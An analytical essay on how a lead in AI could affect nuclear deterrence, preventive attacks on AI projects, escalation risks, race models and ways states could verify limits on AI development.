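Mutual assured destruction depends on each side's *second-strike capability*, its ability to retaliate after a first strike. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could undermine that capability. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, were more doubtful when Luisa Rodriguez interviewed them for 80,000 Hours in November 2025. The table summarizes what an attacker would have to do to prevent retaliation.

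| Method | What it requires | How the defender could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy submarines | Track every submarine at sea and hit them all almost simultaneously | Jam sensors, play recorded submarine noise, patrol protected waters |
| Destroy mobile launchers | Find every launcher deep inside enemy territory within minutes or hours | Use nets, tunnels and dummy vehicles; drive faster; attack satellites |
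| Stop missiles in flight | Detect, track and hit hundreds of warheads in less than 30 minutes | Add decoys or missiles, or deliver bombs another way |
| Disable command systems | Break many separate networks at once, without warning | Isolate networks, bury bunkers, give standing orders to retaliate |

**Submarines.** Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies mostly listen for submarines across tens of millions of square miles of noisy ocean. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors, underwater drones and satellites that detect wakes. But an attacker would need huge numbers of drones or sensors, some in waters where the enemy could destroy them. Winter-Levy cites an estimate by Tom Stefanick that missile submarines will remain reliable for at least 20 years. If AI sped up undersea-sensing research tenfold, as in OpenAI's example, 20 years of research would take two.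 Building and placing the sensors would take longer, and a rival could see it happening.

**Mobile launchers.** Russia and China carry some of their missiles on trucks, which they can hide in tunnels or move under cloud cover. AI is better suited to finding these trucks, because the United States already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. An attacker that didn't know a truck's exact location could bombard the whole area where it might be. AI would make that area smaller, so the attacker would need fewer warheads. Since this improvement could come from software alone, the rival might not know its launchers had become easier to find.

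Better software could improve missile defense by predicting a missile's path and picking out real warheads among decoys, but decoys are usually cheaper than interceptors. A rival can also run misleading missile tests so that AI systems learn the wrong signs. Winter-Levy estimates that an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's, would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years. Even a perfect missile defense would not stop every nuclear weapon. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, and Fearon suggests that a desperate state might smuggle bombs into its rival's territory in advance.

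**Command systems.** The United States uses more than 150 systems to detect attacks and carry nuclear orders. Some countries have bunkers 700 meters underground, which even a direct nuclear hit might not destroy. Winter-Levy thinks AI is most likely to weaken command systems by hacking them. A hack might delay retaliation while the attacker searched for weapons, but it would have to work on secret systems on which the attacker could never safely test it. British submarines also carry sealed letters from the prime minister, which may order retaliation if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system to launch missiles automatically. AI has become much better at hacking since Winter-Levy's interview, so the case against lasting dominance is weaker for command systems than for submarines or missile defense.

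An attacker would probably have to combine several of these methods, and small chances of failure add up. Suppose it has a 95 percent chance of destroying each of a country's 12 submarines at sea and a 99 percent chance of destroying each of its 100 mobile launchers. If these chances are independent, the probability of destroying all of them is 0.95¹² × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 20 percent. One surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. The attacker's odds would be better if a breakthrough that exposed one submarine exposed them all, but the attacker could not be sure of this beforehand.

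Fearon thinks more intelligence would not remove this uncertainty, because a general can choose a plan by flipping a coin in private, and no AI can predict the result without information about the flip. He also cites Edward Geist's argument that combining all the necessary sensor data may be beyond any possible computer. Winter-Levy does not go that far, and does not need to, because an attacker also has to trust thousands of machines to work correctly on the first attempt.

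An attacker may not need to destroy every enemy missile. Under the *damage limitation* approach, which has long influenced American policy, losing two cities is very different from losing 20. If AI let the United States destroy 295 of 300 enemy missiles, some leaders might take more risks in a crisis, and their threats would be more believable. Many academics reply that five missiles would still be an unacceptable disaster. This dispute is about how much loss a government would accept, so technology cannot settle it.

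The other serious objection is that a rival may not have time to respond. Fearon's countermeasures are often simple, and a country does not need the best AI to build decoys, but it does need time to build them and has to know that it is in danger. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a very fast transition to superintelligence could leave a rival vulnerable for a period. They expect the leading state's government to be slow as well, since it would have to test the new capability and persuade a president to risk the country on it.

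They add that technological superiority does not always bring political control, as the United States found in Vietnam and Afghanistan. Those wars show how hard it is to govern a hostile population, but a leading state could destroy its rival with a successful first strike without having to govern it.

### Why belief in dominance matters even if it is false

A government may think a large program is justified if there is even a small chance that losing the race would end its independence. If the belief that being first brings lasting dominance is wrong, experience is unlikely to correct it in time, because nobody can test a disarming strike, and each year without superintelligence is compatible with dominance coming later.

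*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* examines how both technological progress and beliefs about it affect the risks that countries take with AI in nuclear forces. A country that wrongly believed its submarines were vulnerable might let their officers launch without orders from the capital, or communicate with the submarines less to give an enemy fewer signals to intercept. Winter-Levy warns that such steps protect the ability to retaliate but make accidents more likely. The rival would then be in danger even though the fear was mistaken.

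The belief that being first brings lasting dominance is more common in some places than others. Kyle Chan told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy rather than to reach AGI. If he is right, American talk of a contest with one permanent winner could start the race that Rendall and colleagues warn about. Lalwani advises governments to be careful about such statements.

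Underestimating AI could also be dangerous. Fearon assumes that threatened states will hide their launchers, isolate their networks and build decoys. A government certain that AI could never threaten its nuclear forces might neglect these precautions, making a rival's first strike more likely to succeed.

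## Whether states would attack, and whether an attack would work

A government that expects its rival to gain lasting dominance may still decide not to attack. According to Mueller's essay in Kreps and colleagues, a war over AI would require both that the technology give leaders a reason to use force and that they judge force to be worth the risk. States have often had a reason to use force without acting on it. Hostility between leaders is common, but wars between states have been rare, especially in the past 80 years.

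### Why states fight when both would prefer a bargain

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so both would usually prefer some settlement to fighting. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows how a shift in power can lead them to fight anyway, because the rising state can't commit to keep offering good terms once it is stronger.

Suppose the United States and China divide benefits worth 100 a year, such as territory, trade and influence. The winner of a war would take everything, but the war would destroy 10 percent of it. Suppose also that China has a 50 percent chance of winning now and would have only a 20 percent chance after the United States built superintelligence.

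If China and the United States fight now, each can expect 45 a year (half of 90). An equal division without war would give each of them 50. But once the United States had superintelligence, it could expect 72 a year from a war (80 percent of 90), so it would accept no less than 72 in any settlement, leaving China with 28 at most. China therefore does better to fight now, even though both countries would prefer to keep the equal division forever.

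In general, let Δ be the fall in the declining state's chance of winning and *d* the share of the benefits that war destroys. If both states care enough about the future, the declining state fights when

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

The left side of the inequality is how much the rising state's bargaining position improves, and the right side is what the two states together save by avoiding war. In the example, the left side is 0.27 and the right side is 0.1. If war destroyed 25 percent instead, China would get 37.5 by fighting and up to 40 by waiting, so it would wait.

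A settlement is also harder to reach when the change is fast. Suppose each country values a year's benefits 5 percent less than the previous year's. If China's chances fell within a year, the United States could offer it everything during that year, but only 28 a year afterwards. To China, that would be worth the same as a steady 32 a year, well short of 45. If the fall took ten years, the United States could make large concessions throughout, and the two could find a settlement worth more than 45 to China. An intelligence recursion would leave little time for such concessions.

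The example also assumes that a later war would be as destructive as an earlier one. The stronger state leaves its rival a share partly because war would damage it too. If superintelligence let the United States be certain of disarming China with almost no losses, it would have no reason to leave China anything. China would then do better to fight now as long as it had any chance of winning, however destructive the war. But China has little chance of a useful victory over a nuclear power, so this reasoning is more likely to lead it to sabotage than to invasion.

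Powell finds the same problem when striking first gives an advantage. Suppose attacking first raises a state's chance of winning by *f*, being attacked first lowers it by *f*, and war destroys a fraction *d* of the benefits. Bargaining can then break down when 2*f*(1 − *d*) > *d*. If war destroys 10 percent of the benefits, an advantage of six percentage points is enough. Cyber sabotage could create this kind of pressure to strike first, because if an attacker waits, its rival may repair the weakness or strike first.

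Concessions can themselves change the balance of power. A state can accept many small ones without fighting, but may refuse one that would suddenly make its rival much stronger. For this reason, American leaders might refuse to close their largest training clusters, even in return for generous trade terms, if they thought China would use the chance to take the lead.

Better information can make states more willing to fight. Powell points out that British leaders became more certain of Hitler's aims during 1939, and that this made them more willing to go to war. Kreps hopes that clearer evidence about AGI will calm governments, but it could also confirm their fears.

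One objection to applying this model to AI is that it takes the shift in power as given. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* introduces an argument by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro that large, rapid shifts usually result from a state's own decision to arm. The state may never start arming if its rival can see that decision and credibly threaten to attack. War is then most likely when the rival can't tell what the state is doing. For example, the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programs that Iraq no longer had.

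This supports part of the case for MAIM, but unlike a weapons program, AI comes from private companies that develop it mainly for commercial reasons. A government that wanted to avoid provoking its rival would therefore have to restrain a large part of its own economy.

### RAND's study of preventive attack

*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, by Zachary Burdette and colleagues at RAND, examines what would make leaders more or less likely to attack. Clark (2025) quotes the study's four variables in *Import AI 430*. The table shows how each could apply to AI.

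| Variable | More pressure to attack | Less pressure to attack |
|---|---|---|
| The expected shift in power | Leaders expect a sudden and lasting loss of power | They expect AI to spread slowly enough for them to catch up |
| How well an attack would work | The rival depends on a few exposed sites | The rival has dispersed, hardened and duplicate sites |
| What an attack would cost | Leaders think they can hide or contain it | They expect retaliation or a general war |
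| Whether conflict seems inevitable | Leaders expect a stronger rival to attack them or make extreme demands | They think they could live with a stronger rival |

The study analyzed three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. An earlier working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), reached the same conclusions.

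The second finding is less surprising given how the two states' positions differ. A state trying to prevent a monopoly must act on a forecast, usually against a rival that is already ahead. A state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do and may have new weapons against a rival that has not yet caught up. In Powell's terms, it might have a 90 percent chance of winning now and expect that chance to fall to 50 percent once its rival also has AGI. If war would destroy 10 percent of the benefits at stake, it would have a strong reason to fight.

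The United States is the country most likely to have a monopoly on AGI to defend, though American discussion tends to imagine China attacking an American project. CNAS (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, follows the rivalry through several phases, from neither country having AGI to both having it. Jacob Stokes, an American analyst, has written that in some circumstances the United States should consider military strikes on the data centers of a Chinese AGI project, including before China develops AGI. He says the government would need to decide which sites to hit and with what weapons, and to consider the risk of a general war.

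China may also have less reason to attack than the model suggests. Mueller notes that Chinese leaders might doubt Washington's ability to control and use an AGI built by a private American laboratory, and so expect a smaller shift in power. But desperate leaders can choose a war they are likely to lose, as Japan's did in 1941, and Mueller thinks Chinese leaders might feel similarly desperate if they faced a decisive defeat in the race.

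### What leaders would have to believe

According to the RAND study, an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. They would also have to believe that force could stop their rival without starting a general war that might destroy their own state. Leaders are less likely to hold all of these beliefs than any one of them.

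Clark thinks the risk of conflict depends largely on whether leaders are "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AI will transform the world. He sees a dilemma for people who advise governments, because explaining how powerful AI may become could make leaders more willing to attack, while saying little about it would leave them unprepared.

Keeping leaders ignorant about superintelligence seems worse than informing them. They would probably learn about it anyway, from a frightening demonstration and with less time to think. A leader who understands superintelligence may also fear losing control of it, which is a reason to negotiate. Advisers can explain the dangers without promising that the winner will rule the world. Mueller recommends that the leading state avoid exaggerating AGI's military potential, though he concedes that companies trying to attract investors have more influence over beliefs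 about that potential than the US government does.

According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty could strengthen the pressure on leaders to act, since the danger could be enormous, or discourage a risky attack, since nobody knows how large or how close the danger is. Which effect is stronger may change over time. A government can wait for better evidence while superintelligence seems distant, but if it believes that a recursion has begun, waiting may mean losing the chance to act.

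RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* is more pessimistic than Burdette and his colleagues. It models the United States and China in a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each side does better by sabotaging the other. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play or the possibility of preemptive strikes to the model makes the competition worse. But in the model by Abraham and colleagues, repeated play could make restraint easier because each country could punish the other for cheating.

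These two RAND papers do not directly contradict each other. A game can show that sabotage is the best choice given certain payoffs, but not how likely real leaders are to have those payoffs. Burdette and his colleagues judge war unlikely because a range of conditions would have to coincide. Because their judgment is about war, it is less reassuring about covert sabotage, which a government might try because it expected to avoid a war.

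### What earlier attacks achieved

No state has launched a military attack to stop a rival's AI project. The closest comparisons are attacks on nuclear programs, which have had mixed results.

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad before it began operating. Iraq never rebuilt it, but Saddam Hussein then began a larger and more secret effort to make a bomb from enriched uranium. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that Iraq's leaders had been hesitant about seeking a bomb and that the attack made them determined to get one. Iraq still had no bomb a decade later, when its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the effort.

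Israel had a clearer success in September 2007, when it bombed a reactor that Syria was secretly building in its eastern desert. Syria denied that the building had been a reactor, cleared the site and did not retaliate. It is not known to have restarted the project. Syria had depended on North Korean help and had put most of its effort into one building, so it had little to rebuild with, while a leading AI power would have far more.

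Stuxnet, malicious software widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant around 2009. Estimates of how long it delayed Iran's nuclear program range from a few months to about two years. Iran replaced the damaged machines within months, and its total production of enriched uranium continued to grow. The sabotage was inexpensive and killed nobody, but after it Iran knew to look for intruders and had a reason to retaliate with cyberattacks. Iran also built up its own hacking forces, which American officials blamed for attacks on US banks and the Saudi oil company Aramco in 2012.

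In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites and killed several nuclear scientists, and the United States then struck three sites with much heavier bombs. President Trump said the attack had "obliterated" them. American intelligence analysts first estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by only a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar after giving notice, and suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer account for roughly 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. By March 2026, less than a year after the first strikes, the United States and Israel were waging another campaign against Iran.

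During that second campaign, in March 2026, Iranian drones struck Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready* (Balents, 2026) calls this the first deliberate physical attack on private data centers. Iran's Revolutionary Guards then published a list of dozens more facilities belonging to Microsoft, Google and other American companies. The United States and Israel were already at war with Iran, so the attack provides little evidence about whether a state would start a war over AI, and there is no sign that it delayed a frontier model. It does show that a government at war may treat commercial computing as a legitimate target. Mueller had warned that this could happen in a war over Taiwan, even if neither side had gone to war because of AI.

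In most of these cases, the attack delayed the target by a few months to a few years, and in several the target responded by working harder or hiding more of its work. A short delay does not solve Powell's commitment problem, because the rival is no more able to promise restraint than before. The attacker may soon face the same decision against a better-prepared opponent.

Delay can be more useful in a race, though. Israel was not behind Iran, whereas China trails the United States by roughly seven months. If China delayed American development by six months without slowing its own, it would be only about a month behind. The United States would probably try to delay China in return. If both lost six months, the gap would return to seven months, and the world would have six more months but a much more hostile rivalry.

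### How exposed AI projects are

MAIM's supporters are right that large data centers are hard to protect. The supply chain is even more concentrated, since factories in Taiwan make most of the world's best AI chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, supplies the most advanced machines for printing them. Mueller also lists power plants, laboratories and people, from researchers to investors, as possible targets. An attacker can look for the weakest of these, so the defender has to protect them all.

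The most valuable parts of an AI project are information. A company can keep copies of its model weights in several places, and its researchers would still know their methods after the loss of a building. A government could also move an important project to another company's data centers. The United States has so many large sites that, in Mueller's view, crippling its AI industry with physical attacks would take far more than a few low-casualty strikes.

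Suppose a country's stock of AI chips doubles every year, and factories keep delivering new chips after an attack. If the attacker destroyed a tenth of the stock, deliveries would replace the loss in less than two months. To set the country back by six months, as Delaney's estimate of China's response requires, the attacker would have to destroy about 41 percent of the chips. It might achieve more by hitting the few sites with the fastest connections between chips, but only until the developers adapted other sites.

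Attacking the chip factories would have a longer-lasting effect, because new ones take years to build. But existing chips would keep working, so the attack would do little to stop a project already close to success. It would also harm countries outside the dispute and any Chinese companies that still relied on chips from those factories.

Sabotage that developers don't notice might delay a project longer than an explosion would. They could spend months training a model on corrupted data, or mistake interference for an ordinary failure. AI systems are getting better at hacking, which makes such attacks easier, although defenders can use the same systems to find weaknesses first. An attacker would have trouble telling whether the sabotage had worked, and might not know whether to stop or to try something more destructive.

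The leading AI projects look easy to damage but hard to stop. A covert attack could plausibly delay a developer by weeks or months. Delaying it by several years would probably require destroying much of a country's computing capacity and its sources of new chips, an attack that would be very hard to distinguish from a war. This judgment could change if the decisive work depended on one exceptional data center, or if the leading state were only a few weeks from finishing.

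### Escalation between nuclear powers

Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when their nuclear programs were attacked. The United States and China both have them, and either could respond to a limited attack with a much larger one. Suppose ordinary retaliation for sabotage would do China 5 units of harm, and a nuclear war would do another 500. With a 3 percent chance of nuclear war, the expected harm is 20 units. If American domination would do China 200 units of harm, and sabotage were certain to prevent it, China would attack whenever it thought the chance of domination was above 10 percent. If the chance of nuclear war rose to 10 percent, the expected harm would be 55 units, and China would attack only if it thought the chance of domination was above 27.5 percent.

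The numbers are invented, but they show how much the case for attacking depends on small risks that no government can measure. Leaders who are sure they can keep an attack limited will find it far more attractive than leaders who are not.

Physical attacks would be especially hard to limit. Nearly all the Chinese missiles that can reach the American mainland carry nuclear warheads, so American officers who detected a launch might not believe that it was aimed only at data centers. American bombers could attack China with non-nuclear weapons, but they might first have to destroy air defenses and radars. Chinese leaders could take those strikes as the start of an attack on their nuclear forces. Each side would have only minutes to judge the other's intentions.

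Covert attacks are harder to deter because they are less likely to cause an immediate war. Mueller thinks nuclear weapons may discourage large attacks on AI infrastructure, but a threat to respond with them would not be believable below some level of damage, and neither side can be certain where that level is. A threat to retaliate only against the attacker's AI industry may not be enough, because a state that is losing the race might gladly accept damage to its weaker industry in return for damage to its rival's stronger one. An attacker that expects to remain anonymous may not fear retaliation at all.

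Measures that make an attack less dangerous can also make it more tempting. MAIM's supporters would put data centers in remote places so that a strike killed fewer people. Mueller notes that a government could instead place likely targets near civilians, so that its rival would expect a strike to escalate. This might strengthen deterrence, but it would use the government's own citizens as hostages. He also mentions automatic retaliation, which would be more believable than a threat that people would have to carry out, but much worse if it responded to a false alarm.

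A nuclear-armed state does not always respond with nuclear weapons when an enemy attacks its important forces. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to damage nuclear-capable bombers. Russia responded with more conventional missile and drone attacks. But it was already bombing Ukraine heavily, and the loss of some bombers did not threaten its ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack. A government that thought it was about to lose a race for its survival might react differently.

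The closest precedents for an attack on a major power's strategic project are two attacks on China's nuclear program that were considered or threatened but never carried out. In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered attacking the program before China's first test, and asked whether the Soviet Union might cooperate. The Soviet Union was not interested, and a State Department study concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks. China tested one in October 1964. In 1969, after deadly clashes on the Sino-Soviet border, Soviet officials hinted that they might attack Chinese nuclear sites, and one asked an American diplomat how the United States would react. The Soviet Union did not attack, even though China had only a small arsenal. That October, China's leaders left Beijing because they feared a surprise strike, and the two governments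 opened talks about the border.

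## Whether each side can see what the other is doing

A government can sabotage a dangerous project, or respond to cheating on a deal, only if it finds out in time. But the two responses require different kinds of evidence. A president might order sabotage based on one stolen document, but one who accuses China of breaking an agreement has to convince allies, Congress and perhaps the Chinese government. Publishing the document as proof could expose the spy who stole it.

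### What outsiders can observe

Hardware is the easiest part of an AI project to see. A cluster of 100,000 advanced chips, including its cooling, draws about 140 megawatts, which is more power than 100,000 American homes use. It needs power lines, transformers and rows of cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. The chips come from a few factories, so their sale and shipment also leave records.

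Better algorithms are much harder to detect. If a developer found a way to train models with a tenth of the usual computing, its data center would look the same from above but could do the work of ten. Outsiders also can't see models that a company keeps to itself. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* describes a chart OpenAI published in November 2026 that included an internal model well beyond GPT-6.2. Rivals learned how that model compared because OpenAI chose to publish the chart.

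The start of an intelligence recursion may be the hardest thing to detect. It would need many chips, but a data center full of AI systems doing research uses power much like one full of chatbots, so satellite images would not distinguish them. Someone monitoring the network cables might be able to tell them apart, because a chatbot service constantly exchanges data with its customers, while the data from AI systems doing research mostly stays inside the building.

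### False alarms and missed warnings

Jason Ross Arnold's main objection to MAIM, in an essay in AI Frontiers, is that each side may not be able to see what the other is doing. He thinks MAIM's supporters rely too heavily on computing power, chips and data centers as signs of progress, when new algorithms, model designs and more efficient use of data could matter as much. He gives an example of a false alarm, in which the United States sees China stockpiling chips, concludes that it is building superintelligence, and sabotages the project, but China was only preparing a national cloud service. He also describes a missed warning, in which American spies overlook a powerful new model design and China gets superintelligence first.

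Arnold's real-world example is DeepSeek-R1, which appeared in January 2025. The model cost much less than its American competitors, which DeepSeek attributed partly to better algorithms, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. But DeepSeek had described the underlying model and its training cost in a public paper weeks earlier. U.S. officials had failed to appreciate public information, so there is little reason to be confident that they would notice a method the company kept secret.

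Arnold has three further worries. A breakthrough might come faster than spies can report it. Spies would also have a lot to watch, since at least a dozen American laboratories were developing frontier models when he wrote, many of them at several sites. And a spy who can measure a rival's progress can usually steal from that rival too, so each side has reason to treat monitoring as theft. Monitoring is probably easier for China, because American laboratories have weak security and Chinese companies work closely with their government. The United States can also learn something from the models that Chinese companies release openly.

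Even a fairly good warning system could cause mistaken attacks. Suppose China thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the United States has secretly begun a recursion. As in earlier examples, China would lose 20 by attacking and 200 under American domination, so it attacks only if it thinks the chance is above 10 percent, and without more information it waits.

Suppose Chinese intelligence would raise an alarm in 80 percent of cases in which a recursion had begun, and in 10 percent of cases in which it had not. An alarm would increase China's estimate of the probability of a recursion to about 30 percent, so China would attack. Seven in ten of these attacks would hit a country that had not started a recursion. Even so, China would do better on average by acting on the alarms than by ignoring them. If false alarms occurred in only 1 percent of cases without a recursion, about one attack in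 five would be a mistake.

### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

Accurate information can also be harmful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that race to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by neglecting safety. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

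A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* is the level of enmity, and when it is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The table gives the chance of disaster when two teams compete, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
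| **µ = 2, *e* = 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **µ = 1, *e* = 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **µ = 1, *e* = 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when neither team knows anyone's skill. Each team then has an even chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety slightly, by ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *es* to it. But it also takes an extra risk of ε in the half of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *s* is µ/(2*e*), so when µ is 2 and *e* is 1, neither team gains by cutting safety at all.

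A team that knows only its own skill takes more risks the weaker it is. Its safety level is its skill divided by 1 + *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so the danger is greatest when both teams are weak. If both teams know both skill levels, the leader's safety depends on how far ahead it is. When *e* is 1, a leader with a lead of 0.2 can be only 20 percent safe, however skilled it is, because its rival is ready to abandon every precaution. The race is therefore very dangerous when two highly skilled teams learn that they are evenly matched.

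In this model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If one state's score is higher by *k*, it wins with probability

1/(1 + *e*^(−*mk*)),

where *e* is now the usual mathematical constant and *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.2 wins 60 percent of the time when *m* is 2 and 98 percent of the time when *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the result approaches the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

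With full information, two states may learn that they are far apart and neither needs to hurry, or that they are close, which leads both to cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the calming effect is larger unless the race is very decisive. In their main numerical example, with high enmity, full information becomes more dangerous than private information when *m*, which measures decisiveness, passes about 6. At that level, a lead of 0.2 wins 77 percent of the time.

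Cold War races show that hiding progress and revealing it can both intensify competition. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force came to believe that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had learned that the Soviets had four long-range missiles to its own 40. Secrecy had made the race worse, but learning the truth did not end it, and the United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965. In the space race, the United States gave its satellite program low priority until the launch of Sputnik publicly showed how advanced the Soviet Union was. It launched its own satellite within four months.

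They also cite South Africa, which secretly built six nuclear weapons without setting off a regional arms race. This example is weaker support for secrecy because few of South Africa's neighbors could have joined an arms race.

A large gap also does not always make the state that is behind more cautious. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, finds that a laggard avoids risky technology until it catches up if the rivalry is moderate or the laggard is not very capable. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in the same line of research, a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high. If Chinese leaders thought losing would be nearly as bad as a disaster, learning that they were years behind might encourage them to take more risks.

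Openness may also become more dangerous as a race goes on. Early estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their findings on fission. By 1942 American and British officials were much more certain that a bomb would work, and the bomb program became fast and secret. If AI follows the same course, exchanging exact measures of progress would be safest while nobody knows what superintelligence requires, and most dangerous near the end of the race.

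### Secrecy as a cause of war

The models of technology races cover accidents, but secrecy can also cause a war. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) finds that threats can deter a state from arming openly, as described earlier, but that a state able to arm in secret may try to present its new power as an accomplished fact. Its rival knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

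The apparent contradiction with Armstrong and colleagues arises because the two models cover different decisions. Debs and Monteiro model a state deciding whether to start, whereas the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model are already racing and choose only how careful to be. Being able to see that a rival has begun a recursion can therefore prevent both the recursion and a war over it, but two states already racing toward superintelligence may take more risks if they learn that they are level. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, this added risk is serious only when a small lead is very likely to decide the winner.

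Rival governments should therefore try hardest to learn whether the other has crossed an agreed limit, and they don't need to know exactly who is ahead. They would also benefit from seeing each other's precautions. In the models of technology races, a state may know its rival's skill but can't see when the rival cuts corners, so it can't respond. If it could, the two states might agree to keep safety levels high and punish violations, much as repeated play makes restraint possible in the RAND model.

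### How states could check

Researchers have proposed several ways to verify limits on AI, most of which begin with the chips.

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power data | Large data centers and their approximate capacity | Small or disguised sites, and what any site is computing | Usable now |
| Chip location checks | Whether a registered chip is roughly where its owner says | Older, unregistered and many Chinese-made chips | Available for some new chips, but not proven against a hostile government |
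| On-site inspection | The number and type of chips and how they are connected | Undeclared sites and most of the software | Usable soon after an agreement |
| Checks on what chips compute | Whether a declared project keeps to its limits | Chips outside the system, and work the rules did not foresee | Probably years away |

**Satellites and power.** Epoch AI tracks large data centers from satellite images and public records, partly by estimating how much heat their cooling equipment can remove. A government with secret satellites and access to electricity data could do better. But a cheater could divide 100,000 chips among 100 buildings, each drawing only 1.4 megawatts. Dividing the chips would make it much harder to train one large model, which needs fast connections between them. It would be less of a problem for a recursion, because thousands of AI researchers could do much of their work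 separately.

A trusted server can check roughly where a chip is by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within five milliseconds means that the chip is at most about 500 kilometers away along the cable. The chip must sign the reply with a secret key, or another computer could answer for it. Nvidia developed optional location software of this kind in 2025. Trust is a problem. That July, after American lawmakers had proposed mandatory tracking, Chinese regulators summoned the company over suspected "backdoors" in its H20 chips. Both countries would probably need to be able to examine a system's design before they accepted it.

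**Inspection** has the longest track record. The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia to each inspect the other's nuclear forces up to 18 times a year, until Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Inspectors at a data center could count chips and check serial numbers with existing technology. But AI companies would worry that inspectors might steal their model weights, and inspecting one site would not reveal others that the government had never declared.

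The most ambitious proposals are to check the computation itself. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit described a method with three main steps.

1. Chips occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the model weights they are processing.
2. The developer gives inspectors a record of the training run.
3. The inspectors rerun randomly chosen parts of the record and compare the results with the fingerprints.

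Inspectors could repeat random parts of the run instead of all of it. If 5 percent of the record were false, checking 60 random parts would give them a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false part. They would need a computer that both governments trusted, since the record could contain valuable secrets. The method was designed for training, so it would be less useful for catching AI systems doing forbidden research.

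*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent approaches, so that one could catch a violation another missed. One relies on security features inside chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for instance through whistleblower programs. If each approach had a 50 percent chance of missing a violation and all six were fully independent, all six would miss it less than 2 percent of the time. But many of the technologies still have to be built or tested against determined attackers, and a Chinese whistleblower would take enormous personal risks.

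Replacing existing chips with secure ones would also take time. If the world's stock doubled every year and every new chip were secure, chips that weren't secure would still make up an eighth of the stock after three years. The United States and China could check a limit on very large data centers fairly soon, at least for sites they knew about, but a ban on recursion would have to rely mainly on spies, informants and whatever access each side allowed.

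### The dispute over a common yardstick

Even with full access, inspectors would need to know what to measure. A limit on computing becomes less strict each time developers find a more efficient method. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text (Pachocki, 2026). This measure takes some of those gains in efficiency into account.

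A model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text. Its *loss* is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the fragment that came next. Its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of that loss, and a lower perplexity is better. If a model gave the right fragments probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity would be 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely fragments each time.

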